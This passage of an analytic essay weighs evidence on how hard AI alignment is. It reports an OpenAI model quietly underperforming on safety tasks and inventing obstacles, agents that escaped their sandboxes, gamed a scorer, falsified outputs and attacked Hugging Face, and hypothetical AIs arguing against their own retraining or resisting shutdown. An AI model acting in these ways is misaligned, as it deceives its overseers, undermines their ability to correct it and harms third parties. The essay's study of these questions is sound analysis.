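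Reed presented Irving with a counterargument, attributing it to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. If developers train models on tasks that take a week or at most a month, the models won't learn to take over the world, because that takes longer. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument" because a plan that takes years may consist of parts that each take less than a week, and drawing up the plan may also take less than a week. He allowed that the models' poor long-term planning might still save us. Shah's argument gives a reason to expect that training won't directly reward a takeover, but it doesn't show that a system trained on short tasks couldn't carry one out.

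Leike's evidence should only slightly change the view of somebody who takes these threats seriously. They might think today's models had a 0.9 chance of behaving well if alignment is easy, and a 0.7 chance if it becomes hard only later. If they started at even odds, seeing the models behave well should raise their probability that alignment is easy from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

People who feel that the evidence has been much stronger than this may have had another possibility in mind. Suppose there are three hypotheses, each with a probability of one third at the start: alignment is easy, it becomes hard later, or it is hard already. Under the last one, good behaviour today might have a probability of only 0.1. After seeing good behaviour, the probabilities are:

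| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of good behaviour today | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 0.9 | 53% |
| Hard later | 33% | 0.7 | 41% |
| Hard already | 33% | 0.1 | 6% |

Someone who feared that alignment was already hard should be greatly relieved. But most of their remaining worry is that it will become hard later, which is now more probable.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Experiments can test the generalisation argument more directly by training a model on one kind of case and testing it on another. Irving saw generalisation fail at DeepMind in about 2022 with a model called Sparrow. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that more capable models would not make this mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability,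 but said a recent Claude model had refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

Anthropic published a more systematic study, *Teaching Claude Why*, in May 2026. Jon Kutasov, whom Leike credits with most of the work on agentic misalignment, and his colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and compared how well each kind of training carried over. Training directly on cases like those in a misalignment test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. The generalisation argument predicts this result, which shows how a good test score can mislead.

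Other training worked much better. When the researchers taught a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories in which AI systems behave well, also helped. So good behaviour can carry over from advising someone else to acting oneself, even though these are quite different tasks. But people could mark all of the tests, so we can't tell from the study whether good behaviour would also carry over to cases that nobody can evaluate.

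In November 2026, OpenAI reported a case that was harder to detect. Its model GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #194*. OpenAI's report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, says that staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles without admitting it. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

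This is closer to what Hubinger fears than blackmail is. Somebody who saw only the safety tasks might have concluded that the tasks were difficult, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, for reasons OpenAI did not fully identify. But the poor work was associated with the model's ethical doubts, so the motive doesn't look much like a wish for power. OpenAI also says the model could arguably have openly refused some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

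The comparison shows one way to catch a system whose work is hard to follow. Testers didn't have to understand why each solution failed, because they could change the description, keep everything else the same, and count the results. But this works only if they can grade the results, which people can't do with the hardest fuzzy tasks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave researchers evidence about misalignment that did not come from a planned experiment. OpenAI let Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is their full report, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised it under the same title.

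The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and each was supposed to be isolated from the rest. One agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used such a board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat. Within hours they had a way to cheat on any of the exercises. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating, so they spent days trying to disguise what they had done. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. The most common reason they gave was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

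The exercises may have encouraged such behaviour. They told agents to hack, and the investigators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs had no solution of the intended kind. An agent that gets credit only for success has little to lose by cheating on an impossible task. Still, 700 agents attacked another company without being asked to.

The incident supports the generalisation argument. Developers wanted agents that solve problems, but got agents that would do a great deal to obtain a high score. The incident is also a reason to be cautious about low scores on misalignment tests. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had similar incidents in which agents escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks. So a result of "essentially zero" in Anthropic's tests for one kind of misbehaviour did not mean that its agents never misbehaved in use.

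Irving doubts that such faults will stay small. If a model cheats a little now because it can't do more, he sees no strong reason to think it will become good when it can. That is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses the cheating. But while minor cheating reveals something about a model's character, it doesn't show that the model would do something much worse if it could.

Some findings count against the most pessimistic reading. The agents' written reasoning was readable, and they rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part.

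Readable reasoning still didn't make oversight easy. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, too many for three people to read carefully, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself responsible for roughly 5% of the activity. One analysis agent didn't make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second opinion, a different agent suggested that the first analysis had been too harsh. Agents had deliberately falsified some of the recorded output in over 7% of the transcripts, although the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot.

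The investigation also covered only one week of agent behaviour and left out OpenAI's safeguards. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

### Learning from failures

The first-critical-try argument would be much weaker if developers could always fail, learn and try again, as Garriga-Alonso thinks they can. Transformer reports that he expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else, because powerful models need enormous investment, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. If he is right, developers will face a long series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, rather than a single critical try.

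Reed's summary of the interview with Irving gives the standard reply. If a capability experiment goes wrong, developers get a weak model, notice, and try again, but a sufficiently serious alignment failure may be irreversible. Such a failure could happen even if progress is smooth, because gradual change can still cross a critical threshold.

The chance to learn from repeated failures is less reassuring the more dangerous each failure is. Suppose developers have to live through five serious failures before they know enough to align a superintelligence. If each has a 1% chance of being irreversible, they have a 95% chance (0.99^5) of getting through all five. If each has a 10% chance, this falls to 59% (0.9^5). An optimist who assumes 1% and a pessimist who assumes 10% agree that people learn from failures, and differ only about how likely each failure is to be irreversible.

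Developers also have to notice the failures in time. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the dates of the summer's incidents. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet soon afterwards. They started hacking other companies in July, and OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of that month. The worst details came out in August. METR responded by asking companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. That would help people learn faster, as would more decisions like OpenAI's choice not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

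Hubinger points out that, well before any system is powerful enough to take over, developers could lose the ability to tell whether a model is aligned. Even unlimited attempts at alignment might then be no use, because developers couldn't tell whether the last one had failed. They would need a training procedure that they trust in advance, which he calls "one-shotting" alignment. He thinks the best evidence for such a procedure would come from testing it on model organisms, whose faults researchers already know.

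Christiano expects better scoring and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel, Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. His view combines Leike's evidence with Hubinger's worry without contradiction.

### Whether the arguments can be tested

The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, have said that arguments for AI doom are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. They are partly right, because someone could treat all of a model's bad behavior as evidence of danger and all its good behavior as deception, and never have to change their mind.

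Bayes' rule doesn't allow this. In the example above, good behaviour had a probability of 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.7 if it becomes hard later, so bad behaviour has a probability of 0.1 or 0.3. Somebody who started at even odds would move to 75% for "hard later" after seeing bad behaviour, and to 44% after seeing good behaviour. The shifts differ in size, but they have to be in opposite directions. A pessimist who counts the Hugging Face attack as evidence must accept that a year without such an attack would have been evidence against their view.

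An argument can also be hard to test without being unfalsifiable. The claim that a superintelligence will pretend to be good until it can win predicts good behaviour beforehand, so observing good behaviour is only weak evidence against it. But the oversight and generalisation arguments also make predictions about weaker systems, and some of those predictions have already fared poorly. Hubinger had to lower one of his estimates, and Kutasov and colleagues found that ethical training can generalise broadly.

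Pessimists should be equally careful about claiming success. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted", on several levels. The general prediction that capable agents would pursue a trivial goal ruthlessly came true. How much credit it deserves depends on how likely optimists thought such an event was, and few people on either side had written down a probability. The reasoning was also readable and attempts to deceive people were rare, which fits less well with the idea of a system that hides its aims from its makers.

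Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien did at least return to the subject a year after the book that gave their paper its title, to ask how well the book had held up. This is a good habit, but people who grade their own predictions after the event are unlikely to be strict. The exercise would be more convincing if they and their critics agreed in advance on how to score the predictions.

Optimists can make their view unfalsifiable too. If they count every failure that people survive as proof that failures are survivable, then the attack on Hugging Face supports optimism, and so would a much worse one. But anyone alive to discuss past failures will find that humanity survived all of them, whether or not the next one is fatal, so survival alone is very weak evidence. It is more useful to ask whether failures are becoming more serious and whether developers are catching them sooner.

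Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, discussed the future of AI with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, says they agreed on more than he expected. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. They also disagreed about how much we can infer from the mostly pleasant behaviour of current AI about systems that would far outnumber and outthink people. Experiments can narrow this second disagreement, which is about a likelihood ratio.

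Researchers could test this argument by asking people with no accountancy training to oversee models as they prepare a company's accounts, using any scalable oversight method they like. Some of the models would have a hidden fault that makes them conceal losses. Professional accountants would then check how many of the losses the overseers had missed. Before the experiment, both sides would write down how many missed losses they expected, and how that number would change with more capable models. If the overseers kept catching nearly all the losses as the models improved, that would be evidence against the argument.

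## Decide whether the difficulty lies in the problem or in the methods

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with the company accounts, and the overseers missed most of the hidden losses whichever method they used. That result alone wouldn't show whether nobody can oversee such systems, as pessimists could say, or whether the researchers had tried the wrong methods, as the pessimists' critics could reply.

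Even with simple things, it is easy to misjudge whether the difficulty lies in the problem or in the method. When Charles Darwin crossed the Andes in 1835, his party boiled potatoes for hours and left them on the fire all night, but they were still hard in the morning. His two companions blamed the pot, which was new. But water boils at a lower temperature high in the mountains, so any open pot would have failed. The difficulty lay in the problem, but the problem still had a solution, because a pressure cooker would have worked.

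Four questions help to tell a hard problem from a bad method:

1. Does the same obstacle turn up in approaches that share few assumptions?
2. Does the argument assume one kind of design?
3. How much does past failure show?
4. Does the critic's own method escape the objection?

### Whether the obstacle turns up in different approaches

When very different approaches meet the same obstacle, it probably comes either from the problem or from something the approaches still have in common. If Darwin's party had tried gas, wood and coal, the potatoes would have stayed hard each time. The party could then have ruled out the fuel as the cause, but they couldn't have concluded that nobody can cook potatoes at that altitude, because every attempt would still have used an open pot.

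In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does, and that nearly every alignment plan will meet this obstacle. He expects some system to become so good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, that it could threaten the whole world more or less alone. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and expects the system's good behaviour to break down when it happens.

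His reason is that accurate thinking is useful whatever a system wants, so the system learns the same lessons about it from many different training tasks. Nothing pushes the system's goals towards ours as strongly. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, partly by making them enjoy food and sex. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they still wanted the enjoyment and did not adopt reproduction as their goal, so they invented condoms to have sex without conceiving.

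This is only one example, and it differs from AI training because developers can see the problem coming and change the training, which natural selection could not do. Soares grants that this gives them a better chance, but he doesn't think current proposals take advantage of it.

In a second post, Soares went through about a dozen plans and argued that most of them miss this obstacle. These are some of them:

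| Plan | How it should help | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to be truthful | People could ask a system whether it is plotting against them | Nobody knows how to make truthfulness survive the sharp left turn |
| Build a second system that reads what the first one knows | Developers could catch deception early and train it away | The first system may develop concepts that the second can't read |
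| Find a training method that makes systems both capable and aligned | Everybody could use it, and few would want to undo it | Finding such a method is the hard problem |
| Divide the work among many narrow AI services | No single system would be dangerous | Either the services are too weak to matter, or one of them is a dangerous AGI |
| Get AI developers to cooperate | They would have less reason to rush | This gains time but leaves the technical problem unsolved |

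Soares finds the same trouble in plans that have little in common, but he judges them all by the same premise, so his dozen verdicts are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. He objects that several of the plans assume the hard problem away, because they would work only if a system's abilities came mainly from gradual training. If there is never a sharp left turn, most of his objections fail together.

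The review is also mostly imaginary conversations with the people behind the plans. Soares warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals, and he asked only a few of those people to check what he wrote. A reader who wants to use the review as evidence should look up how they answered.

Soares said he might change his mind about the sharp left turn if he saw a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without such a turn. He didn't specify the thresholds, saying only that he hoped to know them when he saw them. AI systems can now prove famous theorems and have not taken over the world, so a critic might claim that AI has passed one of the thresholds. Soares could answer that mathematics was never one of them. Neither side can test the prediction until somebody names the abilities that would count.

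A post from 2026, *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, looks for the reason why so many proposals fail. Its author thinks that such a large "graveyard of failed proposals" suggests a common cause, and finds one in reinforcement learning (RL). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can write down exactly what it means for a machine to serve a particular person. Even "obey whoever uses this terminal" goes wrong if the machine seizes the terminal.
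2. The machine therefore has to learn what serving that person means.
3. People want different things in different situations, so the machine can't learn this just by watching. It has to try things and see what happens, and it has to be fairly competent to do that well.
4. A competent machine can interfere when people try to correct it.
5. Developers normally repair a faulty system by running it, finding the faults and training it again. If the machine interferes with this, its faults remain, and they may become catastrophic.

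Suppose the owner of the bottle factory is training an AI manager. After a year it runs the factory well, but it has wrongly concluded that he cares only about profit, when he also wants to keep his staff. He decides to retrain it. By now the manager knows the business better than he does and can give him many plausible reasons why retraining would waste money.

The post adds that reinforcement learning theory has many discouraging results. For example, in some environments a system can be sure of eventually finding the best behaviour only if it explores so widely that it makes catastrophic mistakes.

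To support the claim of a common core, the post applies the argument to several other approaches. One is to read a system's thoughts and step in when they look bad. The author replies that a competent, misaligned system gains from being hard to read, so developers who restart training whenever they see a bad thought may end up with a system whose bad thoughts they can't see. Another is to reward good reasoning steps as well as good results. But developers would probably have to keep rewarding results to get a powerful system, and rewarding both may favour reasoning that only looks virtuous.

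Two exceptions help to locate the obstacle. The author suspects that systems trained only to make predictions are less likely to interfere with their own training, though they are also much less useful. If people could scan a brain and run the copy on a computer, the copy would share the original person's preferences without having to learn them. Brain scanning is decades behind AI, so this is no practical help, but like the pressure cooker, it suggests that the aim isn't impossible. The difficulty seems to come from building a very capable agent that has to learn its goals through training.

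The argument is informal, and the author wanted to reduce it to an equation relating competence to safety but left that for later. It makes a common obstacle plausible for agents of that kind, and it gives a reason to doubt that a small change in training technique would remove that obstacle.

### Whether the argument covers other designs

An argument can be right about one design and still mislead people about others. The best-known case in AI concerns the perceptron, an early neural network. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't.

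Consider a lamp on a staircase with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", or XOR. Let each input be 1 if its switch is up and 0 if it is down, with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*. To copy the lamp, a perceptron has to meet four conditions:

| Switches up | Lamp | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Off | 0 ≤ t |
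| Top only | On | a > t |
| Bottom only | On | b > t |
| Both | Off | a + b ≤ t |

The two middle conditions together give a + b > 2t. By the first condition, t isn't negative, so 2t is at least t, and a + b must be greater than t. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. One is that a perceptron can't tell whether an image made of black and white dots has an odd number of black dots if each unit in its first layer sees only part of the image. XOR is the same problem with two dots.

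Adding a layer solves the lamp problem. One unit detects whether at least one switch is up, and another detects whether both are. A third unit outputs 1 if the first is active and the second is not. Researchers knew in 1969 that larger networks could do this, but they had no good way to train them.

Many people nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and Minsky and Papert encouraged that reading. In 1971 they wrote that almost nothing was known about what one kind of network with an extra layer could compute, but that they believed it could do little more than a simple perceptron. Unlike their theorems, this was a guess. Historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the field's decline in the 1970s. In 1986, David Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that they could train networks with several layers, and they called the earlier pessimism misplaced.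 Today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

A pessimist about alignment can fairly object to this comparison. Anybody can check whether a network has learned XOR by trying all four combinations of switches, and a network that fails does no harm. Rumelhart and his colleagues could therefore try one training method after another and know when they had succeeded, but we have no similar test for whether a superintelligence is aligned.

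Geometry provides a case in which the methods were certainly at fault. Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one. Each step with those tools amounts to solving an equation no harder than a quadratic, which needs nothing worse than square roots. Dividing an angle of 60° into three requires the cosine of 20°, which is a solution of

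8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0,

and no combination of ordinary arithmetic and square roots gives that number.

But two marks on the ruler are enough, as a method attributed to Archimedes shows:

1. Call the angle AOB, with its corner at O. Draw a circle around O that passes through A and B.
2. Extend the line AO beyond O until it leaves the circle on the far side.
3. Make two marks on the ruler, as far apart as O is from A.
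4. Lay the ruler so that it passes through B, and slide it until one mark is on the circle, at C, and the other is on the extended line outside the circle, at D.

The angle at D is exactly a third of AOB. Let *d* be the angle at D. CD, CO and BO are equal, so in triangle DCO the angle at O is also *d*, which makes the angle OCB equal to 2*d*. Triangle OCB also has two equal sides, so its angle at B is 2*d* as well. AOB is an outside angle of triangle DOB, so it equals the sum of the angles at D and B, which is 3*d*.

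Somebody who said in 1838 that trisecting an angle was impossible would have been right if only a compass and unmarked straightedge were allowed, but people could still do it with a marked ruler. Arguments about alignment also assume limits on the methods allowed, though people don't always state them. For instance, Agarwal's second theorem holds only for checkers that never look inside the system. It doesn't cover checkers that do, just as the proof about trisection doesn't cover marked rulers.

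Wantzel could rule out every construction at once, including those nobody had thought of, because he knew exactly what a compass and an unmarked ruler can do. Complexity theorists have likewise proved that certain families of methods can't settle whether P equals NP. The comparison with alignment fails because nobody has defined "the methods of alignment research" precisely enough to prove anything similar about them. Somebody who proposes a new kind of AI also usually has to ask for some trust, whereas Archimedes could prove that his marked ruler trisects any angle.

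Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the most prominent person to propose an alternative. He now runs research on a different design at his company, AMI Labs. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for AI that is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that large language models rely on fine-tuning.

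LeCun describes the design in a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). The system has a "world model", which predicts what would happen if the system took a given action. Somebody specifies a target, and the system searches for a series of actions that the world model predicts will reach it. If the target is a clear table and unbroken plates, a household robot can reject a plan to tip up the table without having tried it. LeCun says that a language model needs training for the situations it will meet, and that the training always misses some unusual questions.

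This is a reasonable challenge to part of the pessimists' case. The generalisation argument applies less strongly to a system that makes a new plan each time instead of relying on habits from training, provided its world model is still accurate.

The same change doesn't help with choosing the target. For example, the target "clear table, unbroken plates" leaves out the cat asleep on the tablecloth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on proxies showed that such omissions matter more the harder a system searches for ways to reach its target. In an interview, James Manyika asked LeCun what the objective would be in science, where people often don't know what they are looking for. LeCun replied that a system could test predictions it was unsure of, which is a form of curiosity. That is a good way to learn how the world works, but not what people want.

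The second test gives a mixed result. Arguments about fine-tuning language models don't automatically apply to LeCun's design, but the argument about incomplete goals does apply, because it assumes only that a system searches hard for the best way to reach a goal.

### What past failure shows

People have worked on alignment for more than twenty years and have not solved it. This is evidence that the problem is hard only to the extent that they would have been likely to solve an easier one.

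Suppose that the problem is either very hard or moderately hard, and start from even odds. If it is very hard, the probability that nobody would have solved it by now is 0.95. Suppose also that few people have really tried, so that even a moderate problem would still be unsolved with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36, and the probability that the problem is very hard rises from 50% to

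0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7) ≈ 58%.

Now suppose instead that there has been a serious effort, which would have cracked a moderate problem 80% of the time. Failure then has a probability of only 0.2 if the problem is moderate, and the result is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2) ≈ 83%.

Two people can therefore agree that the field has failed and still draw very different conclusions, because they disagree about how hard it tried.

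Soares thinks the field has hardly tried. He is pessimistic because of where researchers direct their effort, which he summed up in his review as "death by problem not assailed". He says it is "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a technical level. He considers alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, as people have done many times, though perhaps somewhat harder because there will be little time to work with general intelligence before it becomes dangerous.

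If he is right about the effort, the 58% calculation is closer to the truth than the 83% one, and past failure is weak evidence that alignment is very hard. He can still be pessimistic, because even a problem of ordinary difficulty will stay unsolved if nobody works on it. But his view is then easier to change than the view that the problem is nearly impossible. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated plans of the kind he considers relevant, he would start to think the odds might be favourable, even if he doubted each plan separately.

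One such plan came from the researcher John Wentworth, who suspects that very different minds will form many of the same concepts because they describe the same world. If so, people might be able to find a concept inside an AI system and make it the system's goal. Soares expected the plan to fail but welcomed it because success would remove a large part of the difficulty.

Soares's estimate of the effort depends on which work he counts. Someone who thinks that research on current language models bears directly on superintelligence will count far more work and see less failure, because some of that research has succeeded. Anthropic, for example, nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour in its tests. Soares would reply that those successes concern a different problem. They can't agree on how much past failure shows until they agree on what the hard part of alignment is.

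Christiano raised a related objection in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He shared many of Yudkowsky's worries but thought Yudkowsky's conclusions were often much stronger than his arguments supported. He argued that the experience of one group, MIRI, is weak evidence of how hard the problem is for everybody else. He also expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures before any critical try.

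More invented numbers show why a single group's failure is weak evidence. Suppose that one research programme has a 10% chance of solving alignment if the problem is moderate and a 0.5% chance if it is very hard. Starting again from even odds:

| What failed | Chance of this if moderate | Chance of this if very hard | Probability that it is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme | 0.90 | 0.995 | 53% |
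| Ten independent programmes | 0.35 | 0.95 | 73% |
| Ten programmes that succeed or fail together | 0.90 | 0.995 | 53% |

Ten programmes that depend on the same idea provide no more evidence than one. MIRI's researchers worked closely together for years and shared many assumptions, so their projects are probably closer to the last row than to the one above it. The same caution applies to an AI company whose projects all rely on human feedback.

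Recent results in mathematics illustrate how little a long record of failure can show about how hard a problem is. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the help of the company's internal Claude models.

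Few problems have had so many talented people try and fail to solve them. Anyone who concluded in 2025 that these problems were therefore out of reach would have been proved wrong on a third of them within a year or so.

The change was also very fast. In August, *Q* (2026), a review of how much AI has accelerated discovery, looked at several well-known lists of open problems and found three problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, that people had solved with AI that year. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of roughly 4,000 problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

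The new AI methods also worked on problems that needed a general proof. Counterexamples, which are often easier to check than to think of, made up only 21% of OpenAI's results. djbinder found that among the 300 most discussed problems, they made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

OpenAI's model had no result for more than nine-tenths of the problems it was given, and 68 of djbinder's top 100 were still open. A new method solves some old problems and not others, and the record of past failure is a poor guide to which ones it will solve.

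This doesn't mean that AI will soon solve alignment in the same way. In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that passes. Forty-two percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer do this checking.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen because a program can check any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Finding such a grid is extremely difficult, but a computer can check one almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

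Nobody has a program that can check in this way whether an AI system is aligned, and a bad answer may pass every test that people know how to run. Mistakes may also do far more harm. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired fourteen others. Those errors harmed no one, but nobody can withdraw a superintelligence that has already taken control.

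Even with a perfect proof checker, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This is the problem of specification again, but in a much milder form, because mathematicians can compare the statement with precise definitions, which alignment researchers mostly lack.

Some parts of alignment research are closer to mathematics because researchers can tell whether a new technique has worked, as with Hubinger's model organisms. Rapid progress is more plausible on these parts than on Leike's "hard fuzzy tasks". The mathematical results are a good reason not to treat twenty years of failure as decisive, but a much weaker reason to expect success.

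### Whether the critic's own method escapes

When critics say that the pessimists chose bad methods, one can test the critics' own proposal against the same objection. If it fails too, the obstacle is less likely to come from the pessimists' choice of methods. The critics may still be right that those methods are bad, but switching to their proposal wouldn't remove the obstacle.

LeCun's design is a good test case because his 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes the "intrinsic cost" module that would hold its basic goals. The module scores every situation for discomfort, a little like pain or hunger, and the system acts to keep that score low over time. The module is hard-wired, and neither learning nor outside interference can change it. LeCun suggests that it could include hunger, pain, curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying human company and disliking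 human pain.

Steve Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, examined this proposal in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He thinks the first group of drives would work against human control. A robot that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Leaving out hunger and pain wouldn't be enough, because the system may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell gives it a reason to stay switched on and gather resources.

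The social drives are supposed to balance this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes therefore worked out one way to build them:

1. People watch video from a robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?"
2. Developers combine the ratings into one score and train a network to predict it.
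3. They freeze the network and put it in the cost module.
4. The robot looks for actions that will lead to high scores.

One way to get a very high score is to strap people into beds and keep them on heroin. They would be joyful, free of pain and full of praise for the robot. Another way is to make films of happy people and adjust the textures until they fool the network. LeCun wants the module to be unchangeable so that the system can't drift towards bad behaviour, but that would also prevent anyone from correcting the network's mistakes.

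A second part of the design, the "critic", has similar trouble. It uses the system's past experience to estimate how much discomfort a plan will cause, so it may badly misjudge a plan that involves newly invented technology.

Byrnes had to guess how LeCun would build the social drives, and LeCun may have a better method in mind. Byrnes doesn't claim the problem is insoluble. Most people care about others to some extent, so some mechanism in the brain must produce this, and he encourages LeCun to help identify it. His argument shows that LeCun has not yet given good reason to expect his design to be safe. It also strengthens the case that the difficulty lies in the problem, because the same difficulty arises in a system quite unlike a language model.

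LeCun remains unworried. In an interview for Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), he called the recent incidents with AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained them.

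He is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented that attack. But OpenAI never asked its agents to break into another company. If the agents really did exactly what they were asked, then it is very hard to ask for the right thing, and LeCun's own design depends on somebody managing it. In his conversation with Manyika, he compared people's future relationship with AI to an academic's relationship with a team of research assistants, and said that even if the assistants are cleverer, "we will still be their boss". Being the boss works with human assistants partly because they usually want to do roughly what they agreed to do. An AI system would need a similar willingness, which alignment has to supply.

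The same test applies to other critics. For example, Goertzel's plan to study early AI systems by experiment works only if the lessons apply to much more capable systems, and the pessimists doubt that they do.

Soares is also pessimistic about the work he favours. He thinks a few researchers supported by MIRI are asking the right questions about how minds work, but he estimated that at the pace of the previous decade they would need about a century to learn enough. By that estimate, their methods would very probably be too late. He allowed that one breakthrough might quickly lead to others, or that fifty people might find something that three to six had missed.

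## Judge the demand for a concrete alternative

Soares doubts that even the work he favours will finish in time. People who hear such a view often reply, "What would you do instead?" Whether this is a good reply depends on what they use it for.

Suppose an engineer tells a town council that its bridge will collapse under a loaded lorry, and a councillor asks what she would build instead. He may mean that she can't be right about the bridge unless she can design a better one. He may be deciding whether to close the bridge and want to know how lorries would cross the river without it. Or he may doubt that she knows much about bridges and want to see whether she could build one.

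| Use of the demand | Best argument for it | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| To rebut a factual claim | Objecting is cheap, so people who never propose anything can object to everything | The bridge is just as weak if nobody can design a better one |
| To help make a decision | People have to choose between options, and the others may be worse | The person who finds a fault may not be the right person to list the options |
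| To test understanding | People who try to build something find out where the difficulty is | Finding a fault often takes less knowledge than repairing it |

Demanding a concrete alternative doesn't rebut an objection. People lose patience with critics because objections are easy to raise, but that doesn't show the critics are wrong. However, some claims that sound factual are really comparisons. If the engineer says the bridge is "too dangerous to use", she may mean it is more dangerous than the ferry, and checking that claim requires inspecting the ferry too.

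### Hibbard's design

Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky demanded alternatives from each other for years. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed a design, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, in which simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire what the simple machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward those machines.

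Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, also called for a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules. He expected the most dangerous systems to run on computers costing $5 billion rather than $5,000, and thought their owners would give them values such as profit or military power unless the public stopped them.

Yudkowsky answered by asking for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said that no one who called for regulation had been able to name one. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that his own argument rested on "the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation", not on having all the answers.

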